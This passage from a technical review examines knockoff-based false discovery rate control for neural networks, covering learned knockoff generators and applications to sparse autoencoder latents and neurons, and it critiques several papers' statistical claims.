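Stopping training early can leave weight on a knockoff even when only the real feature determines the outcome. Suppose the outcome equals one feature with variance 1, and a linear model receives that feature and its knockoff, which correlate at $r$, with weights $a$ and $b$ that start at zero. Under gradient descent with small steps, the sum $a + b$ approaches 1 at a rate proportional to $1 + r$, while the difference $a - b$ approaches 1 at a rate proportional to $1 - r$. When $r$ is close to 1, the sum converges much faster than the difference, so the total weight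 can be nearly correct while still split almost evenly between the two columns.

When their sum reaches 0.9, the weights are 0.67 and 0.23 if the correlation is 0.6, and 0.50 and 0.40 if it is 0.92, the average under the equal-correlation rule in the previous section's genetic study. In the second case, the difference of their squares is only 0.08, compared with 1 at the end of training. But the model already explains about 96% of the outcome's variance, so a rule that stops training once the predictions barely improve may stop there. On noisy data, training for very long makes the network overfit, which raises the threshold.

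If several correlated features predict the outcome about equally well, the strength of the penalty can also determine which of them keeps its weight. The FDR bound still holds as long as each of these effects is as likely to favour a knockoff as its feature.

### Keeping the training symmetric

The coin-flip argument requires that swapping a feature's column with its knockoff's reverses the sign of that feature's $W$ and leaves the other features' $W$ unchanged. For a network with random starting weights, this needs to hold only on average over the random choices made in training, since a seed is as likely to give the advantage to the knockoff as to the feature. DeepPINK's equal starting weights remove this source of noise from the filters, which helps power.

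A seemingly harmless choice of starting weights can easily break the symmetry. Suppose an analyst starts every real feature's filter weight at 1 and every knockoff's at 0, so that the network begins as an ordinary model of the real data, and then stops training early. Training has changed the null pairs' weights little, so they are still close to 1 and 0, and their statistics are all positive. With 10 relevant features and 90 null ones, there may be no negative statistics. The knockoff+ estimate of the false discovery proportion is then 1/100 at the lowest threshold, and the rule selects all 100 features, 90 of them null.

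Choosing among seeds can have a similar effect. If an analyst trains several networks on features and knockoffs together and keeps the one that selects the most features, the choice favours the real columns, because seeds that happen to give null features positive signs produce more selections. The analyst can instead keep the network with the lowest validation error, because that error doesn't depend on which column of a pair is real.

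*SelectPFN* (2026) addresses this by shuffling all the columns, real and synthetic, uniformly at random before the data enter the network. Its theorem states that knockoff+ then controls the FDR exactly for any network, given valid knockoffs. The shuffle matters even for a network designed to ignore column order. Because of rounding errors, the statistics of such a network did not reverse their signs exactly under a swap and were off by about 0.007. For a paired layer, a coin toss for each pair could decide which column takes which position. In the example with starting weights of 1 and 0, this would restore the bound, but the unequal weights would still reduce power.

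### Averaging over penalties

Zou and Tian (2026), in *GRIP2*, avoid committing to one penalty. They feed all the columns into a perceptron and score each column by the size (the Euclidean norm) of its weights into the first layer, $\lVert w_j \rVert$. During training they add the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{2p} \lVert w_j \rVert^{a}$$

where $p$ is the number of features, $\lambda$ sets the strength and $a$, between 0.1 and 1, sets the shape. Lower values of $a$ press harder on columns whose weights are already small, so correlated columns tend to exclude one another. In the simulations, the procedure draws a new $\lambda$ and $a$ every 25 updates and records the column scores at the end of each such block. A run of 5,000 updates gives 200 readings. The statistic is the feature's average score minus its knockoff's, so a feature does well if it stays active under many penalties.

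A separate penalty limits the weights in the later layers. Without it, the network could shrink the first-layer weights and enlarge the later ones to compensate, which would change the scores but not the predictions.

Zou and Tian prove that $W$ changes sign under a swap, which gives the usual FDR bound when the knockoffs are valid. They show that the training objective is the same after a swap if the weights are swapped too. Since a network's objective has many minima, the starting weights must also have the same distribution after the swap, as they do with ordinary random initialisation.

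The evidence for the gains in power comes from experiments. In the main simulation, with 20,000 rows and 500 features, every fifth feature was relevant and had null neighbours correlated with it at up to 0.8. The noise had five times the variance of the signal. At a correlation of 0.8, GRIP2 had the most power, while DeepPINK selected almost no features. The two other network scores that Zou and Tian tried also lost power as the correlation rose, especially above 0.6. One was the average size of the output's gradient with respect to each input, and the other was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. But they trained the networks for both scores without a sparsity penalty, so part of GRIP2's advantage may come from the penalty rather than the averaging.

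They measured stability by the Jaccard similarity of pairs of lists, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of ten that share eight features score 8/12, or 0.67. In the simulation, each trial redrew the rows, the noise and the starting weights together, so the results don't isolate the effect of the seed. The HIV experiment comes closer, since its 50 trials used the same data and varied only the knockoffs and the training. These are the averages over seven drugs at a target FDR of 0.05:

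| Method | Power | FDR against the list | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP2 | 0.222 | 0.043 | 0.533 |
| Lasso, order of entry | 0.191 | 0.037 | 0.514 |
| SHAP scores | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.729 |
| Gradient scores | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.961 |
| DeepPINK | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

DeepPINK has a perfect similarity score between runs because it returned an empty list every time. At a target false discovery rate of 0.05, the knockoff+ rule must select at least 20 features or none, compared with at least 5 at a target of 0.2, which may explain part of the contrast with the 2018 results. GRIP2's lists overlap by only about half between runs. Its lead over the Lasso is modest and varies by drug, and for lopinavir the Lasso found more of the listed mutations (26%, against 11% for GRIP2).

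GRIP2's network in this experiment had a single hidden unit, so the result is only weak evidence about deep networks. Zou and Tian also used the older knockoffs from linear regression here. The proof of FDR control for those knockoffs covers only scores computed from the columns' inner products with one another and with the outcome. A network's scores generally can't be computed this way, so the proof doesn't guarantee the FDR of 0.043 observed here.

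Averaging scores over several seeds helped the other methods little in the simulations, and on smartphone sensor data it sometimes made the SHAP lists less stable. These results are hard to interpret because Zou and Tian say in one place that an ensemble's computation grows with the number of seeds, and in another that a fixed number of training steps is divided among them. If they divided the steps, each network was trained less, which alone could cancel the benefit of averaging.

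### Voting over training runs

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt the order of entry in a Lasso to a neural network. They retrain the network with a range of L1 penalties and record, for each weight, the largest penalty at which it is still non-zero. A column's score is the sum of these values over its first-layer weights. A second version also multiplies in the weights of the later layers.

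They noticed that the selected features changed slightly between training runs on the same data, so they trained the network ten times and kept the features selected in at least half of the runs. With 100 independent Gaussian features, 33 of them relevant, this raised the power of the first score from 0.43 in single runs to 0.79 but lowered the power of the second from 0.94 to 0.48.

These last two figures can't describe the same runs. The vote drops a relevant feature only if more than half of the runs miss it. If the runs miss 6% of the relevant features on average, the vote can drop at most 12%, which leaves a power of at least 0.88. Another entry in the same results gives a standard deviation of 0.88 for a share between 0 and 1, which is impossible over ten experiments. The simulations are therefore weak evidence for any of the filters.

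Liao and colleagues don't prove a bound on the FDR, and three of their choices would be obstacles to proving one. Their threshold rule omits the +1 term. They combine lists of selected features by majority vote, and a bound on the FDR of each list doesn't carry over to the combined list. Their first score also gives a feature a positive sign when it ties with its knockoff, which breaks the symmetry between them. Ties are more likely with few hidden units and a coarse range of penalties. In addition, their knockoffs match only the correlations of the features, and the FDR rose above the target of 0.1 when the features had a skewed Gamma distribution. They therefore present their results as empirical and dependent on the distribution.

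The same penalties can be used to simplify the network by deleting the weights that reach zero first. In one simulation, this cut the training time from 10.4 to 9.3 seconds and left the accuracy at 78%. But finding the penalties requires training the full network many times.

### A constant instead of a knockoff

Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, use no knockoffs. They train a model on the real features only, replace one feature with a constant in held-out rows, and measure how much the loss rises. For standardised features they recommend a constant of about 1.645, the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution. In a linear model where the feature has weight $b$, a constant $c$ gives a score of $(1 + c^2)\,b^2$. A constant of 1 gives the same score as random draws from the column, and 1.645 gives a score nearly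 twice as high. Larger constants raise the score further but also magnify the fitted model's errors.

The method still requires null scores to be positive and negative equally often. Replacing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change the loss, so its score would be exactly zero if both losses were measured on the same rows. Wen and colleagues therefore measure the loss with the replacement on one half of the held-out rows and the loss without it on the other half. The score of an unused feature is then sampling noise, about as likely to be negative as positive. They split the rows afresh for each feature, because a single split would give all the null features nearly the same score, with the same sign. They then select features with a threshold rule like the one for knockoffs, but without the added 1.

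Their theorem bounds the FDR only in the limit of many rows and many features. Among other conditions, the fitted model must approach the best possible predictor, and the number of strongly relevant features must grow. The first condition is a strong one, and a bad learner can produce false discoveries here, whereas in a knockoff analysis it only reduces power. If a model puts opposite weights on two irrelevant near-copies, as in the example from Ewald and colleagues, replacing either column with a constant changes its predictions, so both features would tend to get positive scores. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) also proves a bound in the limit, for gradient scores read from a network after a prescribed number of training steps.

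In return, the analyst doesn't have to know the features' distribution. Wen and colleagues compared their method with knockoffs built for Gaussian features, using a target FDR of 20% and 400 repetitions. In a linear design with 400 rows and 300 features, 15 of them relevant, their method found 94% of the relevant features and the knockoffs found 27%. With 700 rows and 60 relevant features, their method found 40% and the knockoffs found 86%. Both comparisons used a Lasso as the learner.

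A nonlinear design with 100 heavy-tailed features tested the Gaussian assumption. When the features were most strongly dependent on one another, the knockoffs had an FDR of 29.5%. The new method, using an ensemble of a Lasso, random forests and boosted trees, had an FDR of 20.4% and about the same power. With boosted trees alone, a weaker learner, it found 46% of the relevant features, compared with 78% for the ensemble.

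## Knockoffs produced by a learned generator

An analyst who doesn't know the feature distribution can train a neural network to produce the knockoffs instead of assuming that the features are Gaussian. Training uses only the features, so rows with no recorded outcome are as useful as the others.

A knockoff generator has no examples of correct knockoffs for a given table to learn from, whereas an image generator can learn from real images. Its training loss therefore has to measure how badly the knockoffs violate the swap property. The loss also has to penalize similarity between the knockoffs and the original features, because exact copies satisfy the swap property perfectly but give every feature a $W$ of zero.

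### Training losses

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018), in *Deep Knockoffs*, train a network that takes a row $X$ and fresh Gaussian noise and returns a knockoff row $\tilde{X}$. Their loss has three weighted parts:

$$J = \gamma\, J_{\text{MMD}} + \lambda\, J_{\text{second-order}} + \delta\, J_{\text{decorrelation}}$$

The first part uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

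$$D(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(A, A') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(A, B) + \mathbb{E}\,k(B, B')$$

Here $A$ and $A'$ are independent draws from $P$, $B$ and $B'$ are independent draws from $Q$, and $k$ is a similarity score that is close to 1 for nearby rows and close to 0 for distant ones. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, rows are as similar across the samples as within them, so the distance is zero. With a Gaussian similarity score, the distance is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

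Checking every feature's swap at every training step would be slow, so Romano and colleagues check two swaps:

$$J_{\text{MMD}} = \hat{D}\big[(X', \tilde{X}'), (\tilde{X}'', X'')\big] + \hat{D}\big[(X', \tilde{X}'), (X'', \tilde{X}'')_{\text{swap}(S)}\big]$$

The single and double primes mark two halves of the data. The left-hand term swaps all the features with their knockoffs, and the right-hand term swaps a random half of them, $S$, redrawn at each step. Romano and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero exactly when the knockoffs are valid, but training on a finite sample may still produce knockoffs that are far from valid. *Multivariate rank via entropic optimal transport* (2021), which uses the same two swaps with a different distance, warns that drawing only one random set per batch may leave the swap property far from satisfied.

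The second-order part compares means and covariances. It is redundant in theory, but Romano and colleagues found that it often shortened training. The decorrelation part pulls each feature's correlation with its own knockoff towards the value a standard Gaussian construction would give. Without this part, the knockoffs may have little power.

KnockoffGAN (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) trains its generator against an opponent network that tries to detect swaps. Romano and colleagues point out that it trains four interacting networks at once. They expected their own loss to need less tuning, but did not compare the two methods.

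Deep Direct Likelihood Knockoffs (DDLK), by Sudarshan, Tansey and Ranganath (2020), fits a density $q$ to the features by maximum likelihood. It then trains a generator with density $g$ to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions before and after a swap:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(X)\, g(\tilde{X} \mid X)}{q(U)\, g(\tilde{U} \mid U)}\right]$$

where $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ are the features and knockoffs after the swap. Instead of drawing swaps at random, DDLK looks for the one that makes the divergence largest.

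DiffKnock uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. In training, Ge and Lu mix a real row $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and ask the network $\epsilon_\theta$ to estimate the noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon,\; t\big) \big\rVert^2$$

The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 over 1,000 steps $t$. To generate a knockoff row, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. The final step replaces each generated value in a knockoff column with the value of the same rank in the real column.

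Neither this loss nor the generation procedure involves a swap. As Ge and Lu describe the algorithm, the model learns to produce realistic rows but generates each knockoff without using the real row it will accompany, so the two are unrelated.

### Near copies and unrelated rows

A generator that takes the real row as input can memorise its training rows and return each one almost unchanged. The features and knockoffs are then nearly interchangeable, so the FDR stays under control, but relevant features no longer receive higher importance scores than their knockoffs.

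Suppose an outcome is 0.5 times a feature with variance 1, plus noise with variance 1. An analyst has 200 rows and fits an ordinary linear regression to the feature and its knockoff, which correlate at $r$. The estimated difference between the two weights has mean 0.5 and variance $2/(200(1-r))$, which gives these approximate chances that the feature has the larger weight:

| Correlation with the knockoff | Chance that the feature wins |
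|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 69% |
| 0.999 | 56% |

A null feature wins half of the time at any correlation. At 0.999, the relevant feature is therefore almost indistinguishable from a null one.

The opposite failure occurs when the generator misses the dependence between features. Suppose the outcome depends only on $X_1$, and $X_2$ is a null feature that correlates with $X_1$ at 0.8. A valid knockoff of $X_2$ also correlates with $X_1$ at 0.8. If the generator instead returns a knockoff unrelated to $X_1$, then $X_2$ partly predicts the outcome and its knockoff doesn't. A learner that scores each column by its correlation with the outcome then gives $X_2$ a positive $W$ on nearly every data set. With 90 such null features, the knockoff+ rule would select nearly all of them, and more rows would make this more certain.

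A regression on many rows does better because it learns that $X_2$ adds nothing beyond $X_1$. But the shuffled rows in Barber and Candès's experiment have the same defect, and the Lasso's FDR in that experiment was more than twice the target.

DiffKnock's published algorithm has this defect whenever the features are correlated. Ge and Lu prove that each knockoff column has the same distribution as its original, which is weaker than the swap property. They also give a bound in which the FDR exceeds the target by an amount that depends on how much the joint distribution changes when *all* the features are swapped with their knockoffs. This bound can't hold for every learner. If each knockoff row is drawn independently from the right distribution, swapping all the features changes nothing, so the bound implies that the FDR meets the target in the limit of many rows. The 90 null features above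 are a counterexample. The missing dependence changes the joint distribution only when *some but not all* of the features are swapped.

### How far errors raise the FDR

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, derived a bound for knockoffs built from an estimated distribution. Let $P_j$ be the true distribution of feature $j$ given the other features, and $Q_j$ the analyst's estimate of it. They measure the error by a sum over the rows $i$ of the analysed data:

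$$\widehat{\text{KL}}_j = \sum_i \log \frac{P_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; Q_j(\tilde{X}_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})}{Q_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; P_j(\tilde{X}_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})}$$

If the estimate is exact, the sum is zero. A large positive sum means that someone who knew both distributions could tell the real column from the knockoff. For a target $q$, the knockoff+ rule then satisfies

$$\text{FDR} \leq \min_{\epsilon \geq 0}\left\{ q\,e^{\epsilon} + \mathbb{P}\Big(\max_{j\ \text{null}} \widehat{\text{KL}}_j > \epsilon\Big)\right\}$$

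Suppose 50 null features are independent fair coin tosses, and a generator has estimated the chance of a 1 as 51%. Each row adds 0.04 to a feature's sum if the feature is 0 and its knockoff is 1, subtracts 0.04 in the reverse case, and otherwise adds nothing. Over 100 rows, each feature's sum has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.28. The largest of the 50 sums exceeds 0.96 about 2% of the time. At a target of 10%, the bound is therefore roughly $0.1 \times e^{0.96} + 0.02$, or 28%.

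In practice, such a small error would hardly affect the FDR, because slightly more ones in a column don't help a learner find associations with the outcome. The bound is this high because it covers every possible learner, including one designed to detect the difference. Barber and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved much in general. If the sum for one feature reaches $\epsilon$ with probability at least $c$, there is an outcome and a selection procedure whose FDR is exactly $q$ when the estimate is right and at least $q(1 + c(1 - e^{-\epsilon}))$ when it is wrong. For small $\epsilon$ and $c$ close to 1, this lower bound nearly equals $q\,e^{\epsilon}$.

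The sum runs over the analysed rows, so a generator with a fixed error has a weaker guarantee on a larger data set. The generator therefore needs far more training rows than the analysis uses. For Gaussian features that each depend directly on only a few others, Barber and colleagues find that it is enough for the number of unlabelled training rows to be much larger than $n\, s \log^2 p$, where $n$ is the number of analysed rows, $p$ is the number of features, and $s$ is the largest number of non-zero entries in any column of the inverse covariance matrix. With 500 analysed rows, 200 features and $s = 5$, this expression is about 70,000, ignoring unknown constants.

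The theorem assumes that the estimate doesn't depend on the analysed rows and that the knockoffs satisfy the swap property exactly under the *estimated* distribution. A network trained on the MMD loss doesn't provide such a distribution, so an analyst can't put its error into this formula.

### Features that a learner can rebuild

Even exact knockoffs can have almost no power. In the Gaussian example with two features correlated at 0.8, a row with values 1.0 and 0.5 got the knockoffs 0.63 and 1.13. Each feature and its knockoff add up to 1.63, and the two sums are equal in every other row too, so one complete pair and the other knockoff are enough to calculate the remaining feature exactly.

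Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, prove that the same happens with any number of Gaussian features that all correlate at the same $\rho \geq 0.5$. The standard construction minimises the average correlation between features and their knockoffs, which here gives $s = 2(1-\rho)$. The sum $X_j + \tilde{X}_j$ then has variance $4\rho$, and any two such sums have covariance $4\rho$, so the difference between them has variance zero:

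$$X_j + \tilde{X}_j = X_k + \tilde{X}_k \quad \text{for all } j, k$$

Suppose the outcome is $X_1 - X_2$ plus noise. By the equation above, $X_1 - X_2 = \tilde{X}_2 - \tilde{X}_1$, so a model that uses only the knockoffs makes the same predictions as the correct one. In the example row, both give 0.5. The correct model gives both features a positive $W$, while the other model gives both a negative $W$. No amount of data can show which model is right. The Lasso's penalty can't distinguish them either, because the absolute weights add up to 2 in both.

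The weights don't have to cancel exactly. If the outcome is $X_1 - 0.8X_2$, then $0.2X_1 - 0.8\tilde{X}_1 + 0.8\tilde{X}_2$ gives the same predictions, and the absolute weights sum to 1.8 in both models. If the two weights have the same sign, the alternative models have a larger sum of absolute weights, and a Lasso with enough data can find the correct model. Spector and Janson prove that almost every knockoff statistic has power tending to zero in a Gaussian linear model with features of this kind.

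*Power of Knockoff* (2020) describes essentially the same example with the sign of one feature reversed. When two relevant neighbours have equal weights and a correlation of −0.5 or below, the probability that a relevant feature fails to score higher than its knockoff does not fall to zero in the limit.

Spector and Janson's solution is to choose $s$ so that each feature is as hard as possible to reconstruct from the other features and the knockoffs. In the example with correlation 0.8, lowering $s$ from 0.4 to about 0.23 raises each feature's correlation with its knockoff from 0.60 to 0.77, but the other three columns then leave 27% of the feature's variance unexplained, compared with none before. The other real feature alone leaves 36% unexplained. They tested two versions of this method in a wide range of simulations. With correlated features, both often had far more power than the standard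 construction, which never beat them by more than a very slight margin.

The decorrelation part of the *Deep Knockoffs* loss takes its target correlations from the standard construction, so a learned generator that meets those targets on strongly correlated features is likely to have the same problem.

### FDR and power with the wrong knockoffs

Romano and colleagues compared their learned generator with second-order knockoffs, which match only means and covariances. They trained it on 10,000 rows with 100 features, then simulated outcomes that depended on 30 of the features, with a target FDR of 10% and 1,000 repetitions. On Gaussian data, a mixture of three Gaussians and simulated genotypes, both methods kept to the target FDR and had about the same power, so the learned generator's extra computation brought little benefit on these datasets.

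On two other distributions, the second-order knockoffs exceeded the target while the learned ones stayed within it. The first was a heavy-tailed Student distribution. In the second, each row had 30 randomly chosen features that shared a single value, up to a constant factor, and zeros elsewhere. Any two features in this distribution correlate at only 0.29, but they are strongly dependent. A real feature is exactly zero in 70% of rows, while a second-order knockoff drawn from a Gaussian is practically never zero. The learned knockoffs for these data didn't satisfy the swap property exactly either, but they came closer.

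Ge and Lu tested DiffKnock on simulated gene-expression data with 1,000 rows and 50 genes, five of them relevant, at a target false discovery rate of 20%. The genes were correlated at 0.4 to 0.8, so knockoff rows unrelated to the real ones would have been invalid. If the code follows the published algorithm, these results show how much harm such unrelated rows do.

Results depend heavily on how the analyst scores the trained network. When the signal passed through several nonlinear layers, gradient scores had nearly perfect power and an FDR below 20%. With the same knockoffs, filter scores had power below 40% and an FDR that reached 30% at some signal strengths. For an outcome that mixed linear and nonlinear terms, gradient scores again found nearly every relevant gene once the signal was strong, with an FDR below 5%. Filter scores found about 40% to 60% of the relevant genes.

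A network that learns the outcome well from 1,000 rows gives null genes little weight, which may explain why the FDR usually stayed low even though the knockoffs were unrelated. The design also ties FDR to power, because a non-empty list at this target FDR has at least five features, so a list that misses any of the five relevant genes must contain a false discovery.

### Checking a generator

A swap test compares a set of rows in their original form with a different set of rows in which some features have been swapped with their knockoffs. Romano and colleagues apply four such tests to rows that the generator has not seen. One compares covariance matrices, which would miss the problem with many zeros described above. Another pools the two sets and counts how often a row's nearest neighbour comes from its own set. With valid knockoffs, this happens about half the time, and a higher share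 shows that the swap has changed the distribution. The other two use the MMD and a related distance.

The tests need to include swaps of only some of the features, because knockoff rows that are unrelated to the real rows still pass when every feature is swapped. Comparing columns one at a time is an even weaker test. Ge and Lu's final step makes each knockoff column a rearrangement of the real one, so the distributions of real and knockoff columns were certain to match as closely as they report.

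Exact copies pass every swap test, so an analyst also needs to check the correlation between each feature and its knockoff. Even when that correlation is low, a learner may be able to rebuild a feature from the other columns, real and synthetic, which is the problem Spector and Janson describe. Regressing each feature on all those columns shows how much of it a learner could rebuild. This result should be compared with a regression on the other real features alone, because correlated features partly predict one another even without knockoffs.

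Fitting the generator on rows separate from those in the analysis meets one condition of the robustness bound and makes memorisation detectable. The generator has memorised individual rows if the training loss keeps falling while the loss on unseen rows rises, or if knockoffs are much closer to their originals on the training rows than on unseen rows. Rows without outcomes are ideal for training the generator because using them leaves every row with an outcome available for the analysis.

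Knockoffs that fail a swap test may still control the FDR for a particular learner. An analyst can check this by keeping the real features and their knockoffs, choosing some features to be relevant, and simulating an outcome from those features alone. Because the relevant features are known, the analyst can run the full selection procedure and compute the share of false discoveries. Averaging this share over many simulated outcomes estimates the FDR. The trials use the same knockoffs as the real analysis, so they include any defects in them.

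The result applies only to the learner and kinds of outcome simulated, so the analyst should use the intended learner and try several outcomes, including nonlinear ones. With the same knockoffs, one of DiffKnock's gradient and filter scores could pass a trial that the other fails. More runs also make the estimated FDR more precise. If the share of false discoveries has a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, the estimate has a standard error of 0.034 after 20 runs and 0.005 after 1,000.

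## Knockoffs applied to the internal features of a language model

The features in a knockoff analysis can also be activations inside a neural network. At each layer, a language model represents every token of a text as a long list of numbers. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each direction is, and its decoder multiplies the directions by these values and adds them up. Researchers call the values latents. Training minimises

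$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big]$$

where $x$ is the model's activation, $z$ the list of latents and $\hat{x}(z)$ the decoder's reconstruction. The second term pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Those that remain active often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a grammatical structure.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can hold tens of thousands of latents, so many of them will correlate with any label by chance. If 32,768 latents were unrelated to a label, a test at the 5% level would flag about 1,640 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs to bound the share of such false findings.

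### 129 latents for sentiment

The study uses Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and a published sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents for its layer 3. The outcome is whether human labellers rated a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. Because 4,096 sentences were too few to reliably estimate how all the latents vary together, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This selection doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't favour real latents over knockoffs.

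Enkhbayar generated Gaussian knockoffs with the equal-correlation rule and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression to all 1,024 columns, using the difference in absolute weights as $W$. At a target FDR of 0.1, the knockoff+ rule gave a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 latents. The highest-scoring latent, with a $W$ of 1.553, is active on 74% of the sentences, while another with a $W$ of 1.289 is active on only 5.2%.

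The published figures also imply that exactly 11 latents had a $W$ of −0.158 or below, barring ties. With more than 11, the estimated share of false discoveries among the 129 listed latents would have been at least 13/129, which is over the target of 0.1. With fewer than 11, a lower threshold would also have met the target. The estimated share was therefore 12/129, or 9.3%.

Enkhbayar interprets the most negative statistics, which reach −0.445, as a sign of misleading latents that reflect spurious relationships with sentiment. But a null latent gets a negative sign half the time, so several hundred latents should produce some large negative values by chance. The knockoff+ rule relies on these values. Redrawing the knockoffs would help show whether the same latents keep scoring negatively, but the study reports a single random seed.

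Selecting about 25% of the examined latents doesn't support the second conclusion, that the other 75% carry no information about sentiment, because a relevant latent can miss the threshold. The signs of the statistics suggest that more than 25% are relevant. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. If the knockoffs are valid, null latents contribute about equally to both groups, so the excess of at least 152 positive statistics must come mostly from relevant latents. That puts the number of relevant latents at roughly 152 or more (30% of those examined), give or take about 20. A list of 129 latents with 10% false discoveries would contain only 116 relevant ones.

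The selection rule can miss more relevant latents when the knockoffs closely resemble their originals. The equal-correlation rule sets this resemblance through $s$, which is twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Enkhbayar does not report $s$, but adds 0.002 to every variance for numerical stability, which guarantees only that $s$ is at least 0.004. The published algorithm also centres the latents without scaling them, so a latent with variance $v$ has a correlation of about $1 - s/v$ with its knockoff. At the minimum $s$, a latent with variance 1 would have a correlation of 0.996. Knockoffs this similar would not inflate the FDR, but the fact that 383 latents were not selected would then be weak evidence that most of the dictionary is irrelevant to sentiment.

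Selection also means less than the word "real" in the paper's title suggests. A latent counts as null if it adds nothing once the other 511 are known, but the analysis leaves out 32,256 more. Suppose a rare latent responds to the word "dreadful" and a common one responds to negative adjectives in general. If the rare latent isn't among the 512, the common one can be a true discovery merely because it is a proxy for the rare one.

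### Effect sizes and accuracy

Enkhbayar supports the list with two measures of separation. The average $W$ of the selected latents is 5.40 times the average magnitude of $W$ among the others, and the standardised difference between the two groups (Cohen's $d$) is 1.79. Both measures are bound to be large because the groups were split by $W$ and then compared on $W$. If all 512 statistics were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, separating the top quarter and applying the same formulas would give a ratio of about 2.0 and a $d$ of about 2.7, which is higher than the observed $d$.

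The paper also reports a classifier accuracy of 77.4% on the training sentences. According to a figure caption, the classifier used only the selected latents, but according to the text, it used all the latents and knockoffs. The difference matters because more columns allow more overfitting. With balanced random labels, an ordinary linear regression on 1,024 columns of noise would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 training rows, compared with about 57% for 129 columns. The L1 penalty reduces this overfitting by an unknown amount, but the paper's 50% baseline is too low in either case. Accuracy on held-out sentences would show how well the classifier generalizes.

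Enkhbayar suggests researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the FDR bound limits the average proportion of false discoveries over repeated data sets, so even with perfect knockoffs this list could contain 20 false discoveries, more than the 12 that the claim allows.

### Gaussian knockoffs for sparse latents

The abstract says that the guarantee depends on a Gaussian surrogate for the distribution of the latents, but the list of contributions claims FDR control without assuming normality. That claim is wrong, because knockoffs drawn from a Gaussian distribution guarantee FDR control only if the latents are also Gaussian.

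Sparse latents are far from Gaussian. The latent active on 5.2% of the sentences is exactly zero on the rest, so a Gaussian knockoff of it fails the swap property. In the *Deep Knockoffs* experiments, Gaussian knockoffs of features with many zeros gave an FDR above the target.

A logistic regression can favour a null latent over a Gaussian knockoff, even though it doesn't test for zeros directly. Suppose latent A is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and 90% of sentences are positive when A is 1, compared with 30% otherwise. Latent B is active in a random 80% of the sentences where A is 1 and never elsewhere. B is null because it adds no information about whether a sentence is positive once A is known.

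A and B are uncorrelated because B is active only at the middle value of A. If both columns have been scaled to variance 1, the Gaussian knockoff of B is therefore almost entirely fresh noise unrelated to A. The regression has no term for "A equals 1", and B is the best available substitute. B gets a large weight, while its knockoff and A, the latent that matters, get weights near zero. The $W$ of B is therefore positive on nearly every data set. B would add less to the predictions of a learner that can represent the effect of A, such as a decision tree.

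The example shows that the Gaussian assumption can cause false discoveries, but not how many of the 129 latents are false. Enkhbayar reports no swap test and no trial with simulated labels. The robustness bound for estimated distributions doesn't help either, because the covariance matrix comes from the same 4,096 sentences used in the analysis.

An analyst could get better knockoffs by running more unlabelled text through the model and training a generator on the resulting latents. The unlabelled text must resemble the labelled sentences, because the distribution of the latents changes with the kind of text.

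### Neurons and the network's own output

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, used model-X knockoffs to select neurons in image classifiers three years before Enkhbayar's study. Enkhbayar's claim that the study is the first application of knockoffs to interpretability can therefore hold only for a narrower field, such as the latents of sparse autoencoders.

Vu and colleagues used the network's own output for a class as the outcome, instead of a human label. They collected images of that class and, for each layer they studied, recorded the activations and ran knockoffs on those activations and the output. In each layer, they were looking for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, once known, make the layer's other neurons irrelevant to the output.

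To test the selected neurons, the researchers trained a small network to recognise all ten digits, then retrained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. They expected the retrained network to keep treating the ten digits differently. They grouped the images by the activations of ten selected neurons. For even digits, the groups matched the original digits best when there were five groups, one for each even digit.

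They also intervened on the network by adding noise to a layer's activations while largely shielding the selected neurons, then measured how much accuracy remained. In most tests, accuracy stayed higher than when they shielded neurons chosen by four gradient-based methods. On CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, they used the selected neurons to help isolate 150 pneumonia predictions. Only 36.7% of these were correct, compared with 60.6% of all the network's pneumonia predictions.

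The statistical guarantee in Vu and colleagues' study is no stronger than in the language-model study. They estimated the activation distribution from data and treated the effect of errors in that estimate as outside the paper's scope. They set the target FDR between 2% and 10% for the digit network but at 40% for CheXNet. They also repeated the knockoffs 50 times for stability but did not describe a way to combine the runs that would preserve the FDR bound.

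Using the network's output as the outcome brings the analysis closer to what the network does. If activations took every possible combination of values, a null neuron would have no effect on the output. But natural inputs produce only some combinations, so a null neuron may still affect the output when an intervention creates others.

### Why activations don't determine the effect of an intervention

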